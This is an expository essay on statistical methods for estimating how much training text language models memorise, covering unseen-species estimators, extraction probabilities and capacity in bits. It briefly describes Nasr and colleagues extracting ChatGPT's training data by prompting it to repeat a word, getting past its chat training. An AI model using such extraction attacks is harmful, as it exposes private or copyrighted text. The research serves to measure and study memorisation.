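A model that copies more text in a short run has not necessarily memorised more. Pythia 1.4B and GPT-Neo 6B were both trained on The Pile. In a billion tokens of output, Pythia copied 811,384 distinct 50-grams, over a third more than GPT-Neo's 591,475. But when Nasr and colleagues extended the run to several hundred billion tokens, Pythia began to run out of new passages sooner, and GPT-Neo overtook it.

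The early count depends on how often a model copies text and how often a copy is new. The first is the emission rate, which stays constant during the run and has no bearing on the total. Pythia's emission rate was twice GPT-Neo's, but GPT-Neo repeated itself less, with about 27 distinct 50-grams for every 100 copied tokens, compared with 18 for Pythia. When the researchers plotted distinct copied 50-grams against all copied 50-grams, GPT-Neo's curve was higher from the start.

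The chance that a copy is new falls as the run goes on, so projecting the total means predicting how fast it will fall.

### Capture-recapture with unequal chances

Nasr and colleagues found that capture-recapture gives far too low a total for memorised passages. The method estimates a population from the overlap between two catches, which here would be two batches of copied passages. The estimate is too low because a model is much more likely to produce some memorised passages than others. Waiting between catches lets fish mix with the rest of the lake, but it doesn't change a model's chances of producing each passage.

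Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages. In each round of prompting, 100 of them have a 0.5 chance of appearing and the other 900 have a 0.01 chance. A round yields 50 common passages and 9 rare ones on average, or 59 in all. The expected overlap between two rounds is

100 × 0.5² + 900 × 0.01² = 25.09,

so the estimate is about 59 × 59 / 25.09 = 139, instead of 1,000. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the common passages, and the formula treats the rare ones as if they were just as easy to catch.

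The size of the error depends on how unequal the chances are. If C is the standard deviation of the passages' chances divided by their mean, the estimate is roughly the true total divided by 1 + C². When the chances are equal, C is zero and the estimate is right. In the example C² is about 6.2, so the estimate is about seven times too low. Larger catches reduce the error only slowly. If each catch lasted ten rounds instead of one, the estimate would still be about 320.

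Researchers who measured the web had the same problem, and some tried to model the unequal chances. To correct Lawrence and Giles's estimate of the size of the web, Dobra and Fienberg used the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for scoring tests. It gives each page a value for how easy it is to find and each search engine a value for how much it covers, and the two together determine the chance that the search engine has the page. Dobra and Fienberg assumed that the pages' values followed a bell curve and estimated its width, rather than a separate value for every page. The wider the curve, the more pages all the search engines are likely to have missed. The hardest pages to find are missing from the data, so the estimate's accuracy depends on whether the assumed curve fits them.

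Other researchers have worked on databases that outsiders can reach only by query, such as library catalogues. If every document is equally likely to come up, the number of repeats is enough to show what share P of the database a large number of queries has already returned:

total hits / distinct documents = −ln(1 − P) / P.

If every document is equally likely to come up, 1.39 hits for each distinct document means that half the database has been seen. If the chances are unequal, the documents that are easiest to find keep coming up, and the share seen looks larger than it is. In 2006 the computer scientist Milad Shokouhi and his colleagues assumed that this error follows a fixed pattern, measured it on collections of known size, and corrected for it. Their correction overshoots when the sample is large. Another correction, based on how unequal the chances are, works well in simulations as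 long as the researcher already knows how unequal they are.

### What the passages seen once reveal

A different method, the Good-Turing estimate, doesn't require equal chances. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the chance that the next draw will be new as

number of items seen exactly once / number of draws.

If a model has produced 1,000 copied passages, 450 of them only once, the next copied passage has about a 0.45 chance of being new.

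To see why, we can treat each of the 1,000 draws as if it had come last. It would have been new if its passage appears nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 450 draws. The next draw comes from the same model in the same way, so its chance of being new should be about 45%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on this estimate's error that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With 1,000 independent draws, the estimate is within about 0.16 of the true chance at least 95% of the time, and with a million draws it is within about 0.005. The bound holds however unequal the items' chances are.

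But the estimate gives only the combined probability of the unseen passages, not their number. A combined probability of 0.45 could come from 4,500 unseen passages, each with a one in 10,000 chance per draw, or from 45 million, each with a one in 100 million chance.

### From a chance to a total

The passages seen exactly twice help to tell these two cases apart. In the first, a sample of 1,000 draws would contain about 22 rare passages that had come up twice. In the second, it would almost certainly contain none. The statistician Anne Chao used this in 1984 to derive an estimator now known as Chao1:

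unseen items ≥ (items seen once)² / (2 × items seen twice).

In the first case, this gives 450² / (2 × 22), or about 4,600 unseen passages, which is close to the true 4,500. In the second case, the formula divides by zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Chao1 to model outputs, avoids this with a corrected version. With f₁ items seen once and f₂ seen twice, it estimates the number of unseen items as f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)). This gives about 101,000 for the second case, but the true number is 45 million.

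Chao1 is accurate when all the rare items are about equally likely to be drawn. If some are much rarer than others, its estimate is too low, because the rarest add almost nothing to the counts of items seen once and twice. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which uses Chao1 to estimate how much of a musical repertoire a collection covers, explains that the estimate of unseen items is therefore a minimum and the estimate of coverage is a maximum. An estimated coverage of 0.5 means that the collection contains at most half of the repertoire.

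Chao1 still does better than capture-recapture. In the example with 1,000 memorised passages, ten rounds would reveal about 186 of them, with about 83 appearing in exactly one round and 8 in exactly two. From these counts, Chao1 would estimate a total of about 610. Capture-recapture would give about 207 if the same ten rounds were divided into two catches of five.

Nasr and colleagues preferred to project the total by simulation. They started with the number of times each copied 50-gram had appeared. They then used the Good-Turing method to estimate the probability that the next copied 50-gram would be new and the probability of each one already seen, with some smoothing because the counts of rare items are erratic. The simulation picked an outcome at random according to these probabilities, added it to the counts, recalculated the probabilities and picked again. As repeats accumulate, the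 chance of a new passage falls and the curve of distinct passages flattens.

Researchers can run the simulation for as long as they like, but it never queries the model again. Each simulated draw changes the probabilities for the next, so an error in the original estimate can grow.

### How the projections fared

The table gives the projections for four models, each from a billion tokens of output.

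| Model | Distinct 50-grams seen | Good-Turing simulation | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 6B | 591,475 | 3,564,957 | 2,290,163 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 811,384 | 4,366,732 | 2,410,939 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 | 4,233,785 |
| RedPajama 7B | 2,899,995 | 11,329,930 | 5,867,859 |

Nasr and colleagues tested the projection for GPT-Neo 6B by generating 500 times as much text. They found more than 30 million distinct 50-grams, over eight times the simulation's total and 13 times Chao1's. Both figures were meant as lower bounds, so neither was wrong, but they were too low to be very useful as estimates.

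Both projection methods also put Pythia 1.4B above GPT-Neo 6B, as the raw counts from the short run had done, although the long run showed the opposite. Two other estimators that the researchers tried gave the same wrong order.

One likely reason for the low totals is that copied 50-grams are not independent draws. A long copied run adds many overlapping 50-grams at once, and they tend to reappear together. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, describes the same problem with butterflies. Species that like the same surroundings turn up together, so it is more realistic to treat days of collecting as independent than individual butterflies. For a language model, the independent unit would be the output. Eriksson proved that the worst-case error can grow in proportion to the number of items that a single draw can contain, which for a long output can be hundreds of 50-grams.

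Repetition within an output could also lower the projection. If a model writes a rare passage twice in one output, the passage counts as seen twice rather than once, even if the model is very unlikely to produce it after another prompt. This makes the sample look more complete than it is.

*Forking* (2026) reports an underestimate of this kind in ordinary text. It used Good-Turing counts from about 50 million tokens to predict how often new continuations would appear in another 49 million. The predicted rate correctly fell as contexts became more common, but it was too low overall. Predictions from one half of the first set to the other were also too low, so a difference between the two sets could not be the whole explanation. Good-Turing estimation assumes independent draws, and natural text does not consist of them.

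Shuffling the outputs does not solve the problem. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* averages its curves over 150 random orderings, but notes that this only smooths the curves and does not make the draws independent.

### The projection for ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues had much less data for ChatGPT. They asked it to repeat a single word until it began to write other text, some of it copied. For $200 they obtained more than 10,000 distinct copied strings, of which 93% had appeared once and 4% twice. With those proportions, Chao1 would put the total at about 12 times the number seen. The researchers' own simulation gave a lower bound of 1.5 million 50-grams.

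The researchers advised against relying on the projected total for ChatGPT. For GPT-Neo 6B, the projection became accurate only after they had collected 500 million copied passages, and they had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT. A sample that small contains too few repeats to show how the chance of finding a new passage will fall as sampling continues.

Instead, they compared ChatGPT's growth curve with those of other models. ChatGPT produced new passages faster than any model whose weights were public, with very little sign of slowing. Assuming its curve would follow roughly the same path as GPT-Neo 6B's, they estimated that ChatGPT had memorised hundreds of millions of 50-grams, or about a gigabyte of text. The estimate counted only text in their nine-terabyte collection, so they expected the real total to be higher.

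The researchers' guess is more than a hundred times the formal bound, but the evidence for it is weak. They assume that ChatGPT's curve will bend where GPT-Neo's did, although the two models differ in training text and were prompted in different ways. An almost straight curve shows that the total is much larger than the sample, but it would look much the same whether the total was 20 million or 500 million.

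### How far ahead a sample can predict

Statisticians have worked out how far projections of this kind can reach. The problem goes back to the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the answer that Good and Toulmin's 1956 formula produces:

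118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

In general, if f₁ is the number of species seen once, f₂ the number seen twice and so on, and the next sample is t times as large as the first, the expected number of new species is

t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

The formula follows from the chance that a collector misses a species on the first trip and finds it on the second. If the collector expects to catch λ specimens of a species on the first trip, this chance is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding the second factor as a series in λ gives terms proportional to the chances of catching exactly one specimen on the first trip, exactly two, and so on. Summed over all species, those chances are the expected values of f₁, f₂ and the rest, which the collector can replace with the actual counts. For a single further draw, t is 1 divided by the sample size, the later terms are close to zero, and the first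 term is the Good-Turing estimate.

Good and Toulmin's formula works well as long as the second sample is no larger than the first. Beyond that, the powers of t grow so fast that chance variations in the counts dominate the estimate. If Corbet had planned four more years instead of two, t would be 2, and the six species he had caught 15 times would alone add 2¹⁵ × 6, or nearly 200,000, species to the estimate.

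In 1976 Efron and Thisted found a way to shrink the later terms. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) says they treated Shakespeare's known works as a sample and his words as species, to estimate how many words he knew but never used. They multiplied the term for species seen i times by the chance of at least i successes in k trials, where each trial succeeds with probability 1/(1 + t). This chance falls quickly as i rises and is zero when i is greater than k. For Corbet's four-year trip, the method predicts about 102 new species with k = 3 and 106 with k = 5.

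The method had no proven guarantee until Orlitsky and colleagues analysed it. They considered n independent draws, followed by t × n more. They measured an estimator by its mean squared error as a fraction of (t × n)², using the set of probabilities that makes this error largest. They found estimators whose error is at most a constant times n^(−1/t), and proved that no estimator can do fundamentally better. As n grows, the smallest achievable error goes to zero if and only if t grows more slowly than log n. The largest t that keeps the error within any fixed tolerance is proportional to log n.

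This restriction is severe because logarithms grow slowly. Doubling log n means squaring the sample size. At t = 10, the guaranteed error shrinks as n^(−1/10), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many draws.

For GPT-Neo 6B's 2.2 million copied tokens, the natural logarithm of n is about 15. This is only a rough limit on t, because the theorem leaves the constants open and assumes independent draws. But projecting to 500 times as much output is clearly far outside the range where any method can be reliable for every possible model.

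Real data can be easier to project from than the worst case. *Hamlet* has about 32,000 words, 4,804 of them distinct, and Orlitsky and colleagues accurately estimated the number of distinct words from a fifth of the play. For longer projections, researchers have to assume something about the rare items. Eriksson assumes that the number of distinct items grows as a power of the sample size, and estimates the exponent as the share of distinct items seen only once. If this share is 0.5, a sample 100 times as large will contain 10 times as many distinct items.

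GPT-Neo 6B's distinct 50-grams grew about 50-fold when its output grew 500-fold, an exponent of about 0.63. The power-law method would therefore have predicted this growth closely if about 63% of the distinct 50-grams in the first billion tokens had appeared only once. But it would not have given a total, because a power law grows without limit. A model cannot have memorised more than its training text, so the power law must fail at some point.

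Eriksson also found that the order of the data can matter greatly. For messages on a social network, projections that worked on shuffled data failed when the messages were in their true order. He suggests testing a method by using the first part of the data to predict the rest. This check is also sensible for a run of model outputs, but it can't test projections beyond the end of the data.

### How many theorems does a model know?

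Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used the same statistics to estimate how many mathematical theorems a language model can name. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 theorems, checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. They applied Efron and Thisted's estimator to the resulting counts. The table shows four of the results, counting only names that include the word "theorem".

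| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Llama 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o had the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues consider the estimated ranking more plausible because ChatGPT-4o was trained on more text. They tested the estimator by using a half, a third or a quarter of the responses to predict how many new theorems the rest contained, and the predictions were close to the actual numbers.

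These tests correspond to t = 1, 2 and 3, but the totals in the table use t = 100. Li and colleagues chose this value because the estimates levelled off at around t = 80. But the formula makes the estimates level off however many theorems remain unseen, so the levelling off is not evidence that the totals are right. With k fixed at 6, 8 or 10, as in their experiments, the multiplier for each count approaches a constant as t grows. With k = 8, for example, the multiplier for theorems seen once cannot exceed 8, and at t = 80 it is already 7.6.

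Some of the totals are also hard to believe. It is very unlikely that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew 201 theorems while a Llama model with 3 billion weights knew 1,331. Claude probably kept naming the same famous ones. The estimate measures how varied a model's answers are to a particular request. Asking more clearly and for longer lists raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. Estimates of memorised text have the same limitation, because they cover only what one way of prompting would eventually produce.

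Other recent work uses these estimators for more modest purposes. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have, as a way to detect wrong answers. Its method helps most when few answers are available. *UCS* (2026) uses an estimate of unseen variety to choose which worked examples to include in a prompt. A rough estimate is enough for both uses if it leads to better choices.

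### Passages too rare to appear

Estimating a complete total is harder than predicting what the next sample will contain. Orlitsky and colleagues note that statisticians who estimate totals have to assume a minimum probability for every item, because otherwise any number of items could be too rare to show up. If every memorised passage had at least a one-in-a-million chance per draw, five million draws would miss less than 1% of them.

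Language models have no such minimum. Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as a matched control and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. They could extract only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts.

In the books Cooper and colleagues tested, passages with probabilities as low as 10⁻²¹, and lower for some books, still counted as memorised. A 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues found these passages by reading the probabilities directly from the model. No sample of outputs could have distinguished them from passages the model had not memorised.

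## How much do random prompts miss?

A sample of a model's outputs gives little information about memorised passages that the model produces too rarely to appear in the sample. Anyone who has the training text can avoid this problem by sampling passages from it and testing each one for discoverable memorisation. This estimates how much of the text the model has memorised without extrapolating from its outputs.

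### Drawing passages instead of outputs

If a researcher draws 10,000 passages from the training text and the model completes 100, the estimated share is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. The interval depends on how many passages the researcher draws and hardly at all on the size of the training text. This estimate also counts the passages that the model fails to complete, which random prompting does not reveal.

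*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calculated that testing all of The Pile on GPT-Neo 6B would take one graphics processor more than 30 years. Testing a sample of about 50,000 sequences took a few hours.

A uniform sample gives every position in the training text the same chance of being chosen, so the resulting share counts every copy of a passage. To estimate the share of distinct passages, the researcher would have to weight each sampled passage by one over its number of copies. This is the same correction as dividing by a web page's degree, but it is easier here because a suffix array gives the exact number of copies.

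The sampling unit also matters. Barmina and colleagues sampled whole documents and used only the first 50 tokens of each as a prompt. A short notice therefore counts as much as a long report, and no prompt starts in the middle of a document.

### What became of the 1% figure

The often-repeated figure of about 1% comes from experiments by Carlini and colleagues. They drew 100,000 sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens uniformly from The Pile, held back the last 50 tokens of each, and prompted the model with the rest. With 950 tokens of context, GPT-Neo 6B completed 7% of the sequences, compared with 2% for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on different text. From results like these, they concluded that GPT-Neo 6B could reproduce at least 1% of The Pile that GPT-2 could not.

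GPT-2 served here as a rough control, tested on the same text as the model under study. It is a weaker control than a matched one, which tests the same model on other text, because GPT-2 is smaller, worse at prediction, and may have seen some of the same web pages in training.

The more recent tests with 50-token openings found similar rates of exact copying. The rate was 0.74% in Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test and 1.0% to 2.2% for Barmina and colleagues' three models. The calibrated rate for Wikipedia, which uses probabilities instead of greedy decoding, was 2.64%.

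No single estimate has replaced the 1% figure. Lemley and Cooper report that earlier estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers run the test. The rate for Wikipedia also may not hold for the rest of a model's training text, because Wikipedia is only one source and many websites copy it.

Longer prompts reveal much more memorised text. In a sample with many duplicated sequences, GPT-Neo 6B completed 33% of the sequences when Carlini and colleagues supplied 50 tokens and 65% when they supplied 450. Sequence length made no noticeable difference when they held prompt length fixed, so the increase was not because longer sequences are easier to memorise. A longer prompt probably helps by narrowing down which document the model is continuing. Any result for 50-token prompts is therefore a lower bound on how much the model has memorised, and there is no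 obvious prompt length at which to stop.

The completion rate also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, whereas beam search keeps several partial continuations and drops the least probable. Beam search with 100 partial continuations raised the completion rate by just under 2 percentage points on average. Accepting any continuation that appeared somewhere in The Pile had a larger effect, raising the rate from 15.8% to 32.6% for sequences with 100 copies, because many documents begin alike and then diverge.

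Diffusion language models, a newer type, start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in an order that can vary between runs, instead of writing from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that such a model reproduces more training text when it fills in fewer blanks at each step. Its memorisation rate therefore depends on a setting that ordinary models don't have.

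### The same passages tested both ways

Nasr and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-Neo 6B. They checked which passages from a dataset released by Carlini's team appeared in several hundred billion tokens that the model generated from random prompts.

| | Completed from the true opening | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Produced after random prompts | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not produced after random prompts | 3,211 | 11,019 |

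Random prompting found 1,799 of the 5,010 discoverable passages, or 36%. It also found 618 passages that the model had failed to complete when given their openings, about a quarter of its total. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused these failures.

Since each method misses passages that the other finds, some of the 11,019 in the last cell are probably memorised too. If the two methods were independent, the capture-recapture estimate of the total would be 5,010 × 2,417 / 1,799, or about 6,730 memorised passages. Together they found 5,628, which leaves about 1,100 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because both methods are more likely to find passages with many copies.

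The model completed 30% of these passages, but this is not an estimate for The Pile, because the passages almost certainly came from a sample that over-represents repeated text. To study the effect of duplication, Carlini and colleagues had built a second sample with 1,000 sequences from each of many frequency bands, such as sequences that occur 6 to 8 times in The Pile and sequences that occur 724 to 861 times. A uniform sample would contain very few distinct sequences as common as these. With 50-token prompts, GPT-Neo 6B completed 33% of the second sample, which is close to the 30% in the comparison and far above the rate for a uniform sample.

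The 36% figure has the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues found that passages with more copies were easier to obtain by either method. Most distinct passages in a training text have few copies, so random prompts would probably find less than 36% of all the distinct passages that GPT-Neo 6B can complete. Reaching even 36% required generating hundreds of times as many tokens as the billion used to compare models.

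### From a count of 50-grams to a share

That long run produced more than 30 million distinct 50-grams. To turn this into a share of The Pile, we need the number of places where a 50-gram can start, which is nearly equal to the number of tokens.

Carlini and colleagues give The Pile's size as 825 gigabytes and the average length of 50 tokens as 127 characters. If each character takes one byte, The Pile has about 325 billion tokens, and 30 million is 0.009% of that. The share would be 0.03% for the 400-gigabyte version that Nasr and colleagues list, which has some duplicates removed and roughly 100 billion tokens.

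Overlap between the 50-grams matters more. If they all came from very long copied runs, each would add only one new token, and together they would cover about 30 million tokens. If they all came from separate runs of exactly 50 tokens, they would cover 1.5 billion. Nasr and colleagues estimate that GPT-Neo 6B can emit nearly a gigabyte of training text, which falls between these two figures.

| Assumption | Text recovered | Share of The Pile |
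|---|---|---|
| Each 50-gram adds one token | 30 million tokens | 0.009% |
| Nearly a gigabyte in total | About 1 gigabyte | 0.12% |
| No 50-grams overlap | 1.5 billion tokens | 0.46% |

All three shares count each recovered passage once, however often it occurs in The Pile, while the 1% from the uniform sample counts every copy. This difference could explain why random prompts found a third of the discoverable passages in one comparison but seem to have found less than a hundredth in the other (0.009% against 1%). If the average recovered 50-gram had 40 copies, the 0.009% would become nearly 0.4%. That average is plausible for text that is mostly licences and code, but it cannot be confirmed from the count of distinct 50-grams.

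### How many attempts a passage takes

Greedy decoding gives a yes-or-no answer for each passage, which is sometimes misleading. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a 50-token passage that Pythia 12B reproduced correctly for 36 tokens. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding selected a different one, and the output never returned to the passage. When sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

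Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the generation probability directly. They give the model the opening and the true continuation together, then multiply the probabilities it assigns to each true token given everything before it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that this takes a single pass through the model and about as much compute as greedy decoding. Because the model doesn't have to generate anything, the method can measure probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling.

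If the passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of missing it every time in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the number of attempts needed. The last column of the table gives the typical probability of a single token, which is the 50th root of p.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Typical probability per token |
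|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 17 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 299 | 0.91 |
| 0.003% | 100,000 | 0.81 |
| 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.38 |

The calculation assumes that the prompt stays the same and the attempts are independent. Hayes and colleagues checked it by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the formula.

They then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of The Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while the maximum under random decoding was 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The choice of measure could also change which model ranked higher. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but random decoding extracted more from GPT-Neo for every number of attempts.

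Greedy decoding can also make extraction look easier than it is for an ordinary user. If the right token is always the most probable one, with probability 0.9, greedy decoding succeeds every time, but random decoding produces all 50 tokens in only 0.5% of attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing reached the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts per email.

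The 9.04% is an upper limit on what this decoding rule could produce, not a memorisation rate, because with enough attempts a model will also produce some text it has never seen. Hayes and colleagues used emails from a separate spam collection as a control. After 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the Enron emails had at least a 90% chance of having appeared, compared with 0.3% of the control emails. Most of the 4.4% is therefore probably memorisation, although spam is an imperfect control for office email. Enron emails are a small and unusual part of The Pile, so these rates don't apply to the whole dataset.

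### The Da Vinci Code

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied the same measure to books, and Cooper and colleagues later added matched controls. They moved a window along the text of each book, gave the first 50 tokens in the window to Llama 3.1 70B, and computed the probability of the next 50. The windows overlapped heavily, so each character appeared in many of them. They counted a character as memorised if at least one 50-token ending that contained it had a higher probability than any ending from a newer book by the same author.

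By this standard, the model had memorised more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). Only one window from a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, passed the threshold, which is effectively no evidence of memorisation. Raising the thresholds 100,000-fold lowered the first three shares only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%, so most of the result does not depend on borderline cases.

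Much less of this text would appear in a sample. Cooper and colleagues could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, meaning that this part had a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. That is less than a fifth of what counted as memorised, even though the model received the true opening each time and the 100,000 attempts applied to each window separately. Someone using random prompts would not have those openings and would have to spread their attempts over everything the model might write.

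The table of attempts helps explain the gap. A 50-token passage needs a typical token probability of about 0.81 to appear within 100,000 attempts. The threshold for memorisation in *The Da Vinci Code* was a passage probability of about 10⁻²¹, or 0.38 per token. A model that gives each correct token a 50% chance predicts the passage far better than it would an unfamiliar novel, but it will almost never produce all 50 tokens without an error.

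Cooper and colleagues point out that a decoding method other than random sampling can extract some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples. The 12.3% figure therefore applies only to repeated random sampling, and a better method could recover more from the same openings.

These percentages also can't be compared with a share of the whole training text. The researchers chose the books, and famous novels have many copies and quotations online. Overlapping windows raise the figures too, because a character counts if just one of the many windows containing it succeeds. A random sample of separate passages from the same book would give a lower rate.

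### Measuring memorisation in bits

All these methods test whether a model can reproduce a whole passage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead measure how much information about the passage the model holds. They measure this through compression, because a text takes fewer bits to encode with a model's help when the model assigns it a higher probability.

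Some of this saving comes from a general knowledge of language. To remove it, they compare the model with a reference model that represents what anyone could predict, usually a larger model trained on much more text. The number of bits memorised is

log₂(probability under the model / probability under the reference model),

or zero if the reference model does at least as well. Suppose the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻⁴⁰. The tested model has memorised 60 bits of it, yet would produce it only about once in a trillion attempts. A measure based on reproduction would record nothing.

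Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can hold by training small models on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. As they added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

This gives an upper limit, which random prompting cannot provide. At 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-Neo 6B could hold about 22 billion bits. If a reference model needs about 3 bits to encode each token of ordinary text, that is enough to store 7 billion tokens exactly, or about 2% of The Pile. The real limit on distinct text should be lower, because the model also has to store everything else it has learned. The share could be higher if every copy is counted, because storing a licence once accounts for all its copies.

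The limit is much tighter for models trained on more text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, it could store less than 0.1% of that text. Both figures are rough, because the capacity of models with at most 20 million weights may not carry over to much larger ones, and 3 bits per token is only a plausible round number.

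When the researchers switched from random tokens to real web text, they removed duplicates very carefully. As the training text grew, the share of training passages that the models could complete fell almost to the share for unseen passages. The researchers concluded that prediction explained all the remaining completions. Cooper and colleagues object, as they do to Liu's experiments, that the training text may have contained near-copies of the unseen passages. The result probably holds for a typical passage with no duplicates, but it does not carry over to ordinary training text, where much of what models reproduce comes from duplicated passages.

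### What each method requires

The methods that measure the most also require the most access.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | The model's outputs and a searchable copy of the training text, or a substitute | A minimum number of distinct passages |
| True openings with greedy decoding | A random sample of the training text and a model that will continue it | A share, for one prompt length |
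| Probabilistic extraction | The same sample and the model's token probabilities | A share for any number of attempts |
| Bits | The training text, token probabilities and a reference model | Information held about each passage |

To separate memorisation from prediction, the two methods that use true openings also need matched controls.

Outsiders rarely have this access to commercial chatbots. Developers keep the training text secret, so nobody else can draw a random sample from it. An outsider can still test a book that was probably in the training text, but the result applies only to that book. Token probabilities may also be unavailable. Nasr and colleagues noted that in 2023 OpenAI provided them for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct but not for gpt-3.5-turbo. Chat training had made true openings a poor test of gpt-3.5-turbo anyway.

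## Where do the biases of the two methods differ?

Random queries and random prompts both draw some items far more often than others. The table compares the causes.

| | Search index | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A page | A run of 50 tokens that overlaps its neighbours |
| What makes an item easier to draw | Length, varied wording and a high rank | Repetition in training, predictable wording and closeness to the prompts |
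| What cuts the sample off | The limit on results per query | The decoding rule and the maximum length of an output |
| What the operator withholds | Spam, duplicates and extra pages from one website | Text that a chat model declines to continue |
| What can never come up | Pages that no query in the pool returns | Passages that the decoding rule excludes after every prompt |
| Does the target change during measurement? | Often | Not while the weights stay the same |

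A long page is easier to draw from a search index but still counts as one page, whereas each extra token in a run that a model copies adds another 50-gram to the total. Repetition matters more for models. Barmina and colleagues found that the first 50 tokens of a long copy occurred a median of 4 to 149 times in the training text, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

A decoding rule can exclude a passage much as a search engine's limit on results hides a low-ranking page. Many researchers use top-k decoding, which draws each token from the k most probable ones, often with k set to 40. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* points out that, for a given prompt, a passage has a probability of exactly zero if any of its tokens falls outside the top k. Someone running an open model can choose a looser rule, but a search user cannot raise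 the limit on results.

The loosest sampling rule draws from the whole vocabulary, so every possible passage has some chance of appearing. If sampling went on forever, the model would produce its entire training text, including the parts it had never memorised. Counting memorised passages therefore requires a definition of memorisation as well as a sample. Without that definition, even a perfect correction for passages' unequal chances of appearing would count every distinct passage in the training text, memorised or not.

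Search users could switch off some of the filters that hide pages, but chatbots offer no such setting. Nasr and colleagues got round ChatGPT's chat training by asking it to repeat a word, but this method did not work on any other commercial model they tested. If a developer blocks a prompt halfway through a measurement, the sample changes even though the memorised text stays the same.

An open model does not have this problem. Further training can change what it has memorised, though perhaps only slowly. When prompted with openings from Comma's training text, DFM Decoder produced long copies of that text almost as often as Comma did, despite its extra training.

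### Why a passage does not reveal its inclusion probability

A page's text contains most of the queries that could return it. A program can therefore estimate the page's degree by reading the page, and Bar-Yossef and Gurevich needed only a few extra queries to correct the estimate. A passage contains no comparable list of prompts. Its inclusion probability is its generation probability averaged over all the prompts the researcher might use:

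inclusion probability = sum over prompts of (chance of choosing the prompt × chance that the model then produces the passage).

With open weights, a researcher can approximate this average by computing the passage's probability after each of a random sample of prompts. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, did this for LLaMA and OPT models, using 5,000 prompts at a time, to test whether an ending is likely specifically after one opening or after almost any text. Their prompts came from the training text, so their averages are not the inclusion probabilities for five-token probes, but the same calculation works with any source of prompts.

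The average is provably unbiased, and its variance is at most 1/(4c) for c prompts. For 5,000 prompts, the standard error is therefore at most about 0.7 percentage points. This bound is tight enough for a common phrase, but too loose to be useful for a passage with a probability of one in a billion.

The estimate is also likely to be poor if only a few prompts lead to the passage. Tiwari and colleagues divided the probability of each ending after its own opening by its average probability after other prompts. The ratio was 3 for an ending naming the prosecutor Leon Jaworski and 4,052 for one naming a "South Atlantic Sea Zone". These endings were only four tokens long, and the ratios are probably much larger for memorised 50-token passages.

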